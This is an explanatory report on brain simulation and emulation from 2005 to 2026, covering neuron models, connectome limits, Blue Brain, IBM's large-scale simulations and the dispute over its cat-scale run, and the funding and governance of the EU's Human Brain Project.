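# Brain simulation projects and the companies building brain-like AI, 2005 to 2026

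## What it means to simulate, emulate or imitate a brain

Brain simulation is the use of computers to reproduce some of the activity of a brain or part of one. Researchers build the models from measurements of nerve cells and their connections. The work moved from small research groups towards large public programmes after 2005, when IBM and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne launched the Blue Brain Project to model a small piece of mammalian cortex in detail. Governments in Europe, the United States and China have since paid for programmes to map, model or simulate brains, and companies have built chips, algorithms and businesses on ideas from neuroscience.

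These projects differ in what they try to copy. Some teams want a model whose output resembles a brain's. Others want a model whose internal workings also resemble the brain's, and many engineers only want a better computer program that borrows something from biology. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at another.

### Simulation, emulation and inspiration

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation using definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A model is a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the target system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. It is an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. That level has to be specified because a model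 of whole neurons and a model of the individual channels in their membranes could both qualify as emulations.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the diarist's style and opinions well enough to write convincing new entries. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. A test to distinguish a simulation from an emulation therefore has to use situations the model was not fitted to, because both can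 perform well on familiar material.

In practice, simulation and emulation differ by degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven features, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the brain's neurons in the model and the variety of cell types. At the simulation end of their scale, a model has random or invented connections, a single type of neuron and no learning. At the other end, it has a complete and verified connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which), many cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and a time resolution of microseconds. A model has to meet a minimum standard to count as an emulation. They assess its accuracy separately, by how closely its predictions match measurements from the animal. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons. Since neuron count is one of seven features, a network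 as large as a human brain can still rank low if its builders wired it by rough statistical rules.

Builders of brain-inspired AI borrow a principle from the brain without copying any particular brain, and they judge the result by whether it does useful work. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how networks of very simplified neurons could perform logical computations. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built SNARC, a machine of vacuum tubes and motorised dials that learned by reinforcement, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in 1957. The artificial neural networks inside today's language models descend from this work. Most of them have one type of unit, which passes on continuous numbers instead of pulses, so they would rank near the bottom of the emulation scale. Their commercial success does not depend on biological fidelity, and even a perfect emulation of a worm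 might have no commercial use.

### Neurons and the equations that stand in for them

A neuron is a cell that receives and combines signals, which raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane, the membrane potential. When the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, or action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon. The English physiologist Edgar Adrian recorded these pulses from a single nerve fibre in the 1920s and found that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent. At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, and usually triggers the release of a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Slower-acting chemicals, the neuromodulators and neuropeptides, alter how whole groups of cells respond. Some neurons hardly spike at all, and many in the roundworm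 appear to rely on smoothly graded voltages.

Synapses also change with activity, a property called plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds. Others last for hours or days, and most theories of learning and memory rely on these. Under one common rule for the lasting changes, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed.

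Anyone who puts a neuron into a computer has to decide how much of this to keep. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron keeps very little. Its origin, according to Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, is a model that Louis Lapicque proposed in 1907, almost half a century before anyone had a detailed account of the spike. One equation governs the voltage:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

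Here V is the membrane potential, V_rest is the value it settles to without input, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the voltage responds. The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage down more strongly the further it rises above rest. The textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* explains that the equation alone never produces a spike, so the model also needs a rule for spikes. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the program registers a spike and resets V to a lower value.

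Take a neuron with τ = 20 ms, a resting voltage of −65 mV and a threshold of −50 mV, and feed it a constant current for which R I = 20 mV. Starting from rest, and with t in milliseconds, the voltage follows

V(t) = −65 + 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

Without a threshold, the voltage would climb towards −45 mV. It crosses −50 mV when 20 (1 − e^(−t/20)) = 15, so e^(−t/20) = 1/4 and t = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 ms. If the cell then resets to −65 mV and the current continues, it fires every 28 ms, about 36 times a second. With R I at 30 mV, the interval drops to 20 × ln 2, about 14 ms, and the firing rate doubles. Adrian saw the same relation in real fibres, where stronger stimuli produced more frequent spikes. With R I at 15 mV or below, the voltage never reaches the threshold and the cell does not fire.

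A computer can run this model with roughly 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond, which is why it is popular in very large simulations. The model leaves out the voltage and conductance changes that drive a real action potential, as Burkitt (2006) points out in *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model*. It also omits the cell's shape, and in its basic form it cannot fire in bursts. The neuron in the worked case fires at regular intervals, whereas neurons in the living cortex fire very irregularly. Noisy inputs only partly fix this, according to an NYU course handout.

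More elaborate models restore some of the missing biology. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike, and with four adjustable parameters it can reproduce bursts and many other firing patterns. It still has no explicit ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the membrane. Its behaviour can also change with the simulation's time step.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952 includes ion channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived it from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. It calculates separate sodium, potassium and leak currents, and uses extra variables to track how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened. The equations produce a spike with a realistic shape, without a separate rule to impose it. This takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. The basic model still treats the neuron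 as a single point.

Multi-compartment models divide the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and let current flow between neighbours. They can reproduce events in one branch of the dendrites (the cell's input fibres) while the rest of the cell is quiet. Some use thousands of segments, although two to five may be enough for many purposes. These models leave out individual molecules. The most detailed simulations include them, but even on powerful hardware they typically cover at most a few microseconds, while an ion channel may take milliseconds or seconds to function.

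Neuroscientists disagree about how detailed an emulation has to be. Naud and Gerstner, in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, argue that a model can connect single cells with coding and computation without including every detail of ionic flow. According to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, complex models often have many free parameters, and it is difficult to draw general conclusions from running them. But abstract models may leave out something important, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard the necessary level of detail as an open question that only experiments can settle. Adding detail does not guarantee a more faithful model, because every extra channel or segment adds parameters that researchers must measure or guess.

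### Recording, mapping and running

Emulation involves three tasks: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and running a model that combines the two.

Recording neural activity requires a living animal. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but usually in no more than a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging covers far more cells. Researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when calcium enters them during activity, then film the brain through a microscope, commonly at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Modellers adjust a model's unknown parameters until its activity matches one part of the recorded data, then test it on another part that they held back.

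Mapping starts after death, when technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

For the third task, modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the map and fit the remaining unknowns. They can compare the model's activity with recordings, or connect the model to a virtual or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. The second comparison matters because a brain normally works in a loop, in which each movement changes what the animal senses next.

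All three tasks get harder as the number of neurons grows, but recording reaches a physical limit sooner than mapping does. Researchers can keep fixed tissue under a microscope for years, but a brain has to stay alive and working while they record from it. The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, show the scale of the problem.

| Animal | Neurons | Individual neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
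| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 in the whole body | About 150, in the head |
| Fruit fly (adult) | About 130,000–140,000 in the brain; 166,000 with the nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse (adult) | 63–70 million in the brain | Up to about 1 million, at two frames a second |
| Human | 86 billion in the brain | Roughly 100 from a single probe |

A fly's brain has about 450 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse's about 500 times as many as the fly's, and a human's about 1,300 times as many as the mouse's. About 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A team that models only the cerebellum can therefore truthfully say it has modeled most of the neurons in a human brain.

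### What a wiring map leaves open

A connectome can be written as a large table in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, sometimes with a sign to show whether they excite or inhibit. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) notes that such a table leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of the neurons. Researchers might work these out from molecular information, such as the types of receptor at a synapse, but electron microscope images contain little of it.

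The same wiring map can produce different behavior depending on how strong the synapses are. Suppose the neuron in the worked case has ten synapses from neurons that fire steadily. If each synapse adds 1 mV to R I, the total is 10 mV and the neuron never fires. If each adds 2 mV, the total is 20 mV and the neuron fires after 28 ms.

Whole networks have the same ambiguity. *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome* (2015) reports the general result that anatomy does not uniquely determine a network's dynamics, although observing the dynamics can narrow down the anatomy. Direct evidence comes from the worm, whose wiring researchers published in 1986. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated its head neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict,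 partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Modellers therefore fill the gaps with estimates, which can determine the conclusion. To show that an animal's wiring matters, they commonly compare a model built on the real connectome with one built on a shuffled copy. They often tune the parameters until the real version performs well and then use the same settings for the shuffled one, which biases the comparison towards the real wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports a strong case of this bias in a trained model of the fly's visual system. One comparison method scored a mirror-image connectome below a spatially shuffled one in all 50 trained versions, even though parameters exist that would make the mirror image perform nearly as well as the real connectome.

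Learning rules are harder to determine than synaptic strengths. A connectome records one brain at one moment, but plasticity is a change over time, so two synapses that look alike in the images could respond differently to the same experience. Experimenters must follow molecular changes in living tissue for hours or days to measure lasting plasticity directly. Many models omit plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues leave it out of both designs for which they estimate computing requirements, and acknowledge that such emulations could not form new memories.

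The wiring still carries information. Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2014), in *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, proved that for some networks without loops the wiring diagram rules out certain computations, whatever the properties of the individual neurons. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compares the fly larva's real network with scrambled versions in which each neuron keeps its number of partners and its total outgoing strength. These coarse features account for the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring governs how inputs reach their targets and how activity is organised in the mushroom body, a centre for learning in insects.

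Researchers might also infer some of the missing numbers from better images. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the tissue under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) proposes adding molecular labels so that software could estimate the strength and timing of each connection from images of the tissue. To pass the proposed test, the resulting model would have to predict how a circuit responds to disturbances that were not used to fit the model.

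## 2005–2012: IBM, Blue Brain and the first record simulations

In 2005 nobody had mapped the wiring of any piece of mammalian cortex down to single synapses, so researchers simulating cortex had to generate the connections from statistics. The number of neurons in a model therefore depended mostly on how many the computer could handle. Over the next seven years, researchers using IBM's supercomputers raised that number from a few million to hundreds of billions, and they quarrelled over what the increase meant.

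As early as 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on a cluster of only 27 processors. Izhikevich, who devised the two-variable neuron model that carries his name, finished the simulation on 27 October at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego. According to his account, which *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces, the network had 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion (10^15) synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 300 mm square and parts of the thalamus, the structure that relays signals to and from the cortex. One second of activity took 50 days to simulate, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. At one byte each, the synapses would have filled about a petabyte, so the cluster cannot have held them all in main memory at once.

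The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which electrodes also detect in living brains, and clusters of its neurons moved between active and quiet states. It had no plasticity, so it could not learn. Izhikevich had doubts about the point of the exercise, writing that he had always been more interested in the smallest and simplest brain that would show intelligence. The more detailed model he published with Gerald Edelman in 2008 had one million neurons, compared with 100 billion in the earlier simulation, with several compartments each and 22 basic cell types.

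Records for neuron count were also easy to beat. Intelligence Realm, a company that ran its calculations on volunteers' home computers, claimed to have simulated more than 700 billion neurons by April 2009. Its website disappeared after November 2010.

### How Blue Brain rebuilt a piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain began in 2005 and modelled a much smaller piece of brain in far more detail. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), was known for his experiments on spike-timing-dependent plasticity. According to the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, IBM wanted to show what Blue Gene/L, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, could do. EPFL bought its Blue Gene/L at a reduced price because the design was still a prototype. The machine had about 8,000 processors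 in four racks, cooled with water from Lake Geneva. According to Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*, each processor would handle one to ten detailed neurons, while the whole machine could handle up to 100 million simple ones.

That early report mentioned the possibility of simulating an entire human brain within a decade. In 2009 Markram publicly promised to do it. Terrence Sejnowski, another neuroscientist, quotes his claim about a human brain in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*: "we can do it in 10 years". Markram wanted to investigate Alzheimer's disease, autism and depression with the model. He also hoped for a conscious machine that would one day talk back to him, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009).

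The work started with slices of young rats' cortex, kept alive in a dish. Researchers injected current into single neurons, recorded how they responded, and sorted the cells into types by shape, position and electrical behaviour. Since nobody could record every cell, they had to assume that neurons of one type all behave alike. For each type, modellers then built a simulated neuron with hundreds of compartments and adjusted its ion channels until it responded to current as the recorded cells had.

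Next they filled a virtual block of tissue with copies of these neurons, in the layers and proportions found in the animal. They inferred the wiring from geometry, using software to find places where one model cell's axon came close enough to touch another's dendrite and to put synapses at a random selection of them. Neuroscientists call the assumption behind this step Peters' Rule. For the model published in 2015, the team also limited the number of synapses to match counts from real tissue. They then ran the block on the supercomputer and compared its activity with laboratory recordings.

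By the end of 2007 the group had built its first model of a column of rat cortex, with about 10,000 neurons and some 30 million synapses. Markram said the remaining task was to scale it up. Eight years later, he and a large team published a model in the journal *Cell* with about three times as many neurons. It covered about a third of a cubic millimetre of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (Borges, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) lists over 31,000 neurons of 207 types and 37 million synapses for the *Cell* model.

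The *Cell* paper reported that the model reproduced the results of a range of experiments without further tuning. When the team changed the simulated level of calcium around the cells, the activity switched between synchronised waves and irregular firing. Borges and colleagues rebuilt the model in different software and found the same switch, so the effect did not depend on Blue Brain's code. But they used the original project's cells and wiring data, so any errors in those would have carried over.

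The wiring was the weakest part of the model. Neurons in the 2015 version have about 1,200 synapses each on average, compared with a common estimate of 10,000 in the brain. Many of the missing inputs would come from outside the block. Even in a full cubic millimetre of cortex, about half of a neuron's inputs arrive from elsewhere, and modellers have to replace them with artificial signals. Seung also objected to Peters' Rule itself. He wrote that experimenters had already found violations of it, and that if the connections were wrong, the simulation would be wrong too. He conceded that Markram could add a real connectome later.

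Blue Brain's later work supported part of this objection. The project built a larger model of the rat's somatosensory cortex with about 4.2 million neurons, roughly 2 percent of those in a rat's brain. The shape and position of cells were enough to reproduce the targets of one class of inhibitory neurons. Two other classes connected more selectively than the geometry predicted, and the modellers needed extra rules for them.

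A lack of computing power also held the project back. In 2019 Idan Segev, a computational neuroscientist who worked on it, said in a talk that a model of the whole mouse cortex was complete but had become too demanding for the team's supercomputers. The team was exploring whether an artificial neural network could replace each detailed neuron, which would save time but no longer model the biological mechanism inside the cell.

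Blue Brain closed in December 2024 after almost twenty years, funded mostly by the Swiss government. It left a set of open-source tools and an atlas of the cell types in 737 regions of the mouse brain. It never simulated a human brain, and by the end its stated aim was to reconstruct the mouse brain. Markram had pursued a simulation of the human brain through the separate Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013.

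### IBM's mouse, rat and cat

IBM meanwhile had a second brain project of its own. Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at its Almaden laboratory in California, used the Blue Gene machines to study how to build a small, low-power computer on the brain's principles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later funded the work through its SyNAPSE programme. Modha (2007) reported in February of that year on his team's first network, which was about half the size of a mouse's cortex. It had 8 million neurons, each with 6,300 synapses arranged in an artificial pattern, and one second of activity took ten seconds to compute.

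The runs grew quickly after that:

| IBM run | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Memory | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-mouse scale, December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 4,096 | 1 TB | 10 |
| Rat scale, 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 32,768 | 8 TB | 10 |
| 1% of human scale, March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32,768 | 32 TB | 100–1,000 |
| Cat scale, November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 147,456 | 144 TB | About 640 at one spike per neuron per second |
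| Compass, October 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,572,864 | 1.5 PB | 1,542 |

IBM's accounts give slightly different neuron counts for the rat. A November 2007 post gives 55 million (Modha, 2007), while *Archives for 2009* gives 56 million in one place and 58 million in another (Modha, 2009).

The number of synapses closely followed the machines' memory, with 16 to 20 bytes of total memory per synapse in each of the first four runs. The team made its simulations as large as the available computers' memory allowed. In their paper on the cat-scale run, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) say that their simulations used effectively all of the machine's memory.

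That paper describes two networks of single-point neurons. The larger had 1.6 billion neurons, with wiring based on a statistical map of the cat's cortex, and ran about 643 times slower than real time per hertz of average firing rate. The slowdown depends on the firing rate because the program has to deliver every spike to thousands of synapses. If each neuron fired once a second, simulating a second of activity took about 11 minutes, and at five times that rate it would have taken almost an hour. The smaller network had 0.9 billion neurons, 9 trillion synapses and simpler wiring, and ran 83 times slower than real time per hertz. Berkeley Lab (2009), one of whose scientists worked on the project, called the result "near real-time", but neither figure supports that description.

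In one demonstration the team fed the network a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched the activity spread through the layers of the simulated cortex. Modha said the spread looked much like what experimenters see in real brains, but the network was not learning the logo. He also wrote that the rat-scale and cat-scale simulations did not behave like the animals. He predicted from the growth of supercomputers that a human-scale simulation might run in near real time in 2019, on a machine with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of one exaflop (10^18 operations a second). Markram's ten years also ran out in 2019, and neither forecast came true on time.

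### The quarrel over the cat

IBM announced the cat-scale run on 18 November 2009 at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. The next day the team won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. Within days Markram wrote a furious letter to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, and sent copies to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* covered the accusations. The letter, which jbenet (2012) posted online in full, has six numbered objections.

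Markram's main scientific objection was that IBM had simulated neurons as points, with no branches and no detailed ion channels. This was accurate, and IBM had described its neurons as single-compartment models. But he went too far when he called the synapses "totally trivial". They reproduced four types of synaptic channel and changed strength with activity, and the model included delays along the axons. All of this was far simpler than in Blue Brain.

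He also denied that the run was a technical achievement. He wrote that any of several existing simulators could have done it on a big enough computer, and that his own group had run tens of millions of such points in a benchmark test four years earlier. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, disagreed. He told IEEE Spectrum that he did not think other simulators could handle 147,000 processors, and that IBM had divided the work among them with a deviation of only 0.3 percent. His university was a subcontractor to IBM's competitors in the DARPA programme, so he had no obvious reason to flatter IBM. The run deserved its prize, which was awarded for computing.

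The charge that IBM had deceived the public is harder to judge. Modha regularly corrected journalists who wrote about a cat brain, and insisted on "cat-scale". But the publicity encouraged the mistake. Berkeley Lab described the run as significant progress towards a computer with the brain's abilities for sensation, perception and cognition, although the simulation had tested none of these.

The insults reflected a real disagreement about how to use computing power. According to early figures, EPFL's machine could simulate between 8,000 and 80,000 detailed neurons, or 100 million simple ones, so one detailed neuron took as much computing power as about 1,200 to 12,000 simple ones. At that rate, the 31,000 neurons of Blue Brain's 2015 model are equivalent to between about 40 million and 400 million simple ones, a range that includes both IBM's rat-scale network and its model at 1 percent of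 human scale. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* reports that modellers of the cerebellum face the same trade-off between detail and the number of neurons.

Both approaches had advantages. A larger network of simplified neurons can include the distant regions that supply much of a neuron's input, which a model of a small block of cortex leaves out, and it can run with modest amounts of biological data. Detailed neurons are less likely to omit something the brain needs, but they have many more unknown parameters. Sejnowski suggested in Scientific American that Modha and Markram compare their models directly to find out how much function the simplified neurons lose.

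Such a comparison would have needed a measure of success, and neither project had a good one. Seung replied to the letter that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how one could know that Markram's own model was any better. Rhythms and waves could not show which model was better, because Izhikevich's network had produced them in 2005 with simple neurons and no learning. Researchers could not compare the models' behaviour either, because both lacked senses, muscles and a cerebellum. Sejnowski thought the models' activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like anything a cat does.

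### Half a trillion neurons in 2012

IBM set its next record with a new program, Compass, and a different kind of model. By then Modha's team was designing TrueNorth, a chip with circuits that imitate neurons, and Compass simulated large numbers of the chip's building blocks, called cores, before the chip existed. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes each core as a grid with 256 input lines on one side and 256 neurons on the other. Wherever the grid has a connection, a spike on the input line changes the neuron's voltage. The program updates these leaky integrate-and-fire neurons once every simulated millisecond and sends their spikes to other cores.

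An earlier Compass run had simulated 65 billion neurons, 388 times slower than real time. In October 2012 the team moved to Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with over 1.5 million processor cores. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports a simulation of 2.084 billion TrueNorth cores, with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, that ran 1,542 times slower than real time. It covered 500 one-millisecond steps, so half a second of simulated activity took about 13 minutes.

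The totals follow from the chip's design. Multiplying 2.084 billion cores by 256 neurons per core gives about 530 billion neurons, and multiplying the cores by the 65,536 crossings in each grid gives 137 trillion synapses. The synapse count therefore includes every crossing, whether or not the model had a connection there. Each synapse was a single bit, 1/32 of the storage a synapse had needed in the cat-scale simulator, which helped the team fit 15 times as many synapses into about ten times as much memory.

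IBM's network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only 256 synapses per neuron. Izhikevich's run seven years earlier had fewer neurons but about seven times as many synapses in total. IBM's team divided the cores into 77 regions and connected them according to a wiring diagram of the macaque brain, with random connections inside each region.

The team had chosen the size because DARPA wanted an architecture with 100 trillion synapses, which is within the range of textbook estimates for the human brain (60 to 240 trillion). Wong and colleagues state that they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain, and Modha (2012) repeated this in his announcement, *10^14*. IBM used the program mainly as an engineering tool, to check the chip's design, estimate its power use and try out applications such as image classification and robot navigation before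 any hardware was ready.

In the same month as IBM's announcement, a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun, a model with a little over two million simple neurons that performed eight tasks. For example, it could recall a list of items or work out the rule behind a number sequence and continue it. Communications of the ACM contrasted it with Blue Brain, whose simulations had not yet performed image recognition or a simple memory task.

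## 2013–2023: The EU's Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a research programme in neuroscience and computing that the European Union launched in October 2013 and supported for ten years. Its first leader, Blue Brain founder Henry Markram, wanted to use it to simulate a human brain. Neuroscientists protested against his plans in 2014, and the next year the project's board took control from him and his two co-directors. The work then shifted towards brain atlases, medical models and software for other laboratories to share. The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain.

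### Winning flagship status

In July 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, invited proposals for "flagships", ten-year technology projects costing about €1 billion each. According to *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014), the Commission judged proposals on scientific vision, impact on society and the size of the research community taking part. The last criterion gave Markram good reason to recruit widely, and his team initially counted on more than 240 laboratories.

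The neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent joined the Human Brain Project (HBP) although they disagreed with parts of the proposal and with some of the promises used to sell it. They wrote that such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again, and that they had trusted the participants to settle the details together. On 28 January 2013, the European Commission chose the HBP and a project on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, over four other finalists.

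Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* recounts that Markram renewed his 2009 promise and gave the project a decade to simulate the human brain at the level of cells. EPFL also promised new computers, since a brain runs billions of processing units on no more power than a light bulb. Markram argued that drugs for mental disorders had largely been found by trial and error and that the project could find better ones.

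The partners promised less in their grant contract for the first phase, which is reproduced in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. They agreed to build first versions of six computing platforms, covering brain data, brain simulation, supercomputing, medical records, brain-like chips and robotics. They would "ultimately" emulate the brain's computational capabilities, but the contract set no date for this. "Emulate" here seems to mean only matching what a brain can do.

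Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not part of the Human Brain Project, told Scientific American that it might never have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

### What the billion euros counted

Many people thought the EU had given Markram a billion euros. The Italian supercomputing centre Cineca described the whole sum as support from the European Commission in its announcement, *Human Brain Project funded by the EC as flagship project*. Theil (2015) still wrote in *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* that the Commission had awarded Markram $1.3 billion.

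The €1 billion was an estimate of spending from all sources. Under the flagship rules, the Commission would pay for a core project, about half of the total. The other half would come from "partnering projects", for which researchers had to find money from national agencies, regional governments or private funders, and then persuade the HBP's leaders to accept them. Frégnac and Laurent put the Commission's share at about €430 million after the first phase, and called the other half "entirely hypothetical". When the Commission signed a long-term agreement with the project in 2015, it too counted universities, industry and member states among the sources of the €1 billion, according to insideHPC's *European Commission Funds Human Brain Project Through 2020* (2015).

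The EU's actual grants were as follows:

| Period or purpose | EU grant |
|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | €54 million |
| April 2016 to March 2018 | €89 million |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | €88 million |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | €150 million |
| Supercomputing and data services, awarded January 2018 | €25 million |
| Total | €406 million |

The Human Brain Project's funding is usually given as €607 million, roughly 60 percent of the announced €1 billion. The project's final report, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, includes partner contributions in that sum, so partners supplied about €201 million. The EU's grants after the first phase came to €352 million, about four-fifths of what Frégnac and Laurent had expected, so partners accounted for most of the shortfall. Research Professional News had already reported in March 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to take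 part.

### The open letter of 2014

The revolt began over the plan for the project's second phase. Three people ran the HBP: Markram, the physicist Karlheinz Meier of Heidelberg University and the neurologist Richard Frackowiak of Lausanne's university hospital. In spring 2014 they proposed to cut back experimental neuroscience, end work on non-human primates and dissolve the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and attention. All 18 of its principal investigators resigned, including its director. The leaders argued that the core budget should pay for the platforms, which had to come first, and that cognitive research could continue in partnering projects.

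On 7 July more than 150 researchers published *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). By September about 750 people had signed it, and the total later passed 800. The first signatories included experimenters and former participants in the project. Winfried Denk and Moritz Helmstaedter, who map the wiring of neurons, also signed. The first signatories also included theorists who build mathematical models of the brain, such as Peter Dayan and Haim Sompolinsky, so the letter was not a protest by laboratory scientists against computers.

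The signatories wrote that many laboratories had refused to join at the start because the approach was too narrow, and that the new plan narrowed it further. They asked the Commission for a transparent review of the project's science and management. If their conditions were still not met after the review, they wanted the money moved to ordinary neuroscience grants, and suggested distributing it through the European Research Council, which funds individual investigators. They also pledged not to apply for partnering projects. Those projects were supposed to bring in half of the budget and much of the data, so a boycott could seriously damage the Human Brain Project.

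In *Nature* that September, Frégnac and Laurent argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. The HBP had no detailed connectome to guide the wiring, no common format for data collected under different conditions, and no biological hypotheses for its simulations to test. They feared that the project had become a costly expansion of Blue Brain. Their fear was well founded, because Blue Brain had no measured wiring even for the block of rat cortex it published in 2015, and a human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons as that block. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, also objected that the HBP's researchers had no idea how to make such a large system learn.

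Supporters compared the HBP to the Human Genome Project, which biologists had also criticised at first. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and that its obstacles were mostly technological. By contrast, nobody had agreed on a test for a finished brain simulation. Frackowiak compared the HBP to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Frégnac and Laurent rejected this comparison too, because physicists at CERN share large instruments to test hypotheses they have already formulated.

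The critics objected that the Commission had given one university and three investigators nearly all the power over design, management and money. Those investigators also had a say in which outside projects could join, and on what terms. The graphene flagship, by contrast, put the leaders of all its subprojects on its executive board and generated little controversy. The governance objection was probably the critics' strongest argument, because it held even for people who liked the idea of simulating a brain.

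According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's members replied that they were saddened by a letter that divided the field, and invited the signatories to discuss their concerns. Markram later told Scientific American that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

### Mediation and a change of course

In September 2014 the project's board of directors started a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre that was a partner in the HBP. He chaired a committee of 27 scientists from inside and outside the project, which published a 53-page report in March 2015. Theil writes that all but two members agreed with the critics almost point by point.

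The committee advised the HBP to choose a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available, to bring cognitive and systems neuroscience back into the core, and to reserve part of the budget for open calls to outside groups. It also told the project to describe its mission accurately to the public. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the brain simulation was to be broken into smaller, better-defined computing problems, each modelling a specific element of anatomy or function.

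The Commission's own reviewers reached similar conclusions that month and wanted reforms by June. The board had already voted on 26 February to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015), and a 22-member governing board took over its decisions. Markram called the recommendations constructive in Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. In a presentation to funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) described the Commission's review simply as positive.

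The project's managers changed several more times between 2016 and 2020. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich who maps the human brain, became scientific director in 2016 and held the post until the project ended.

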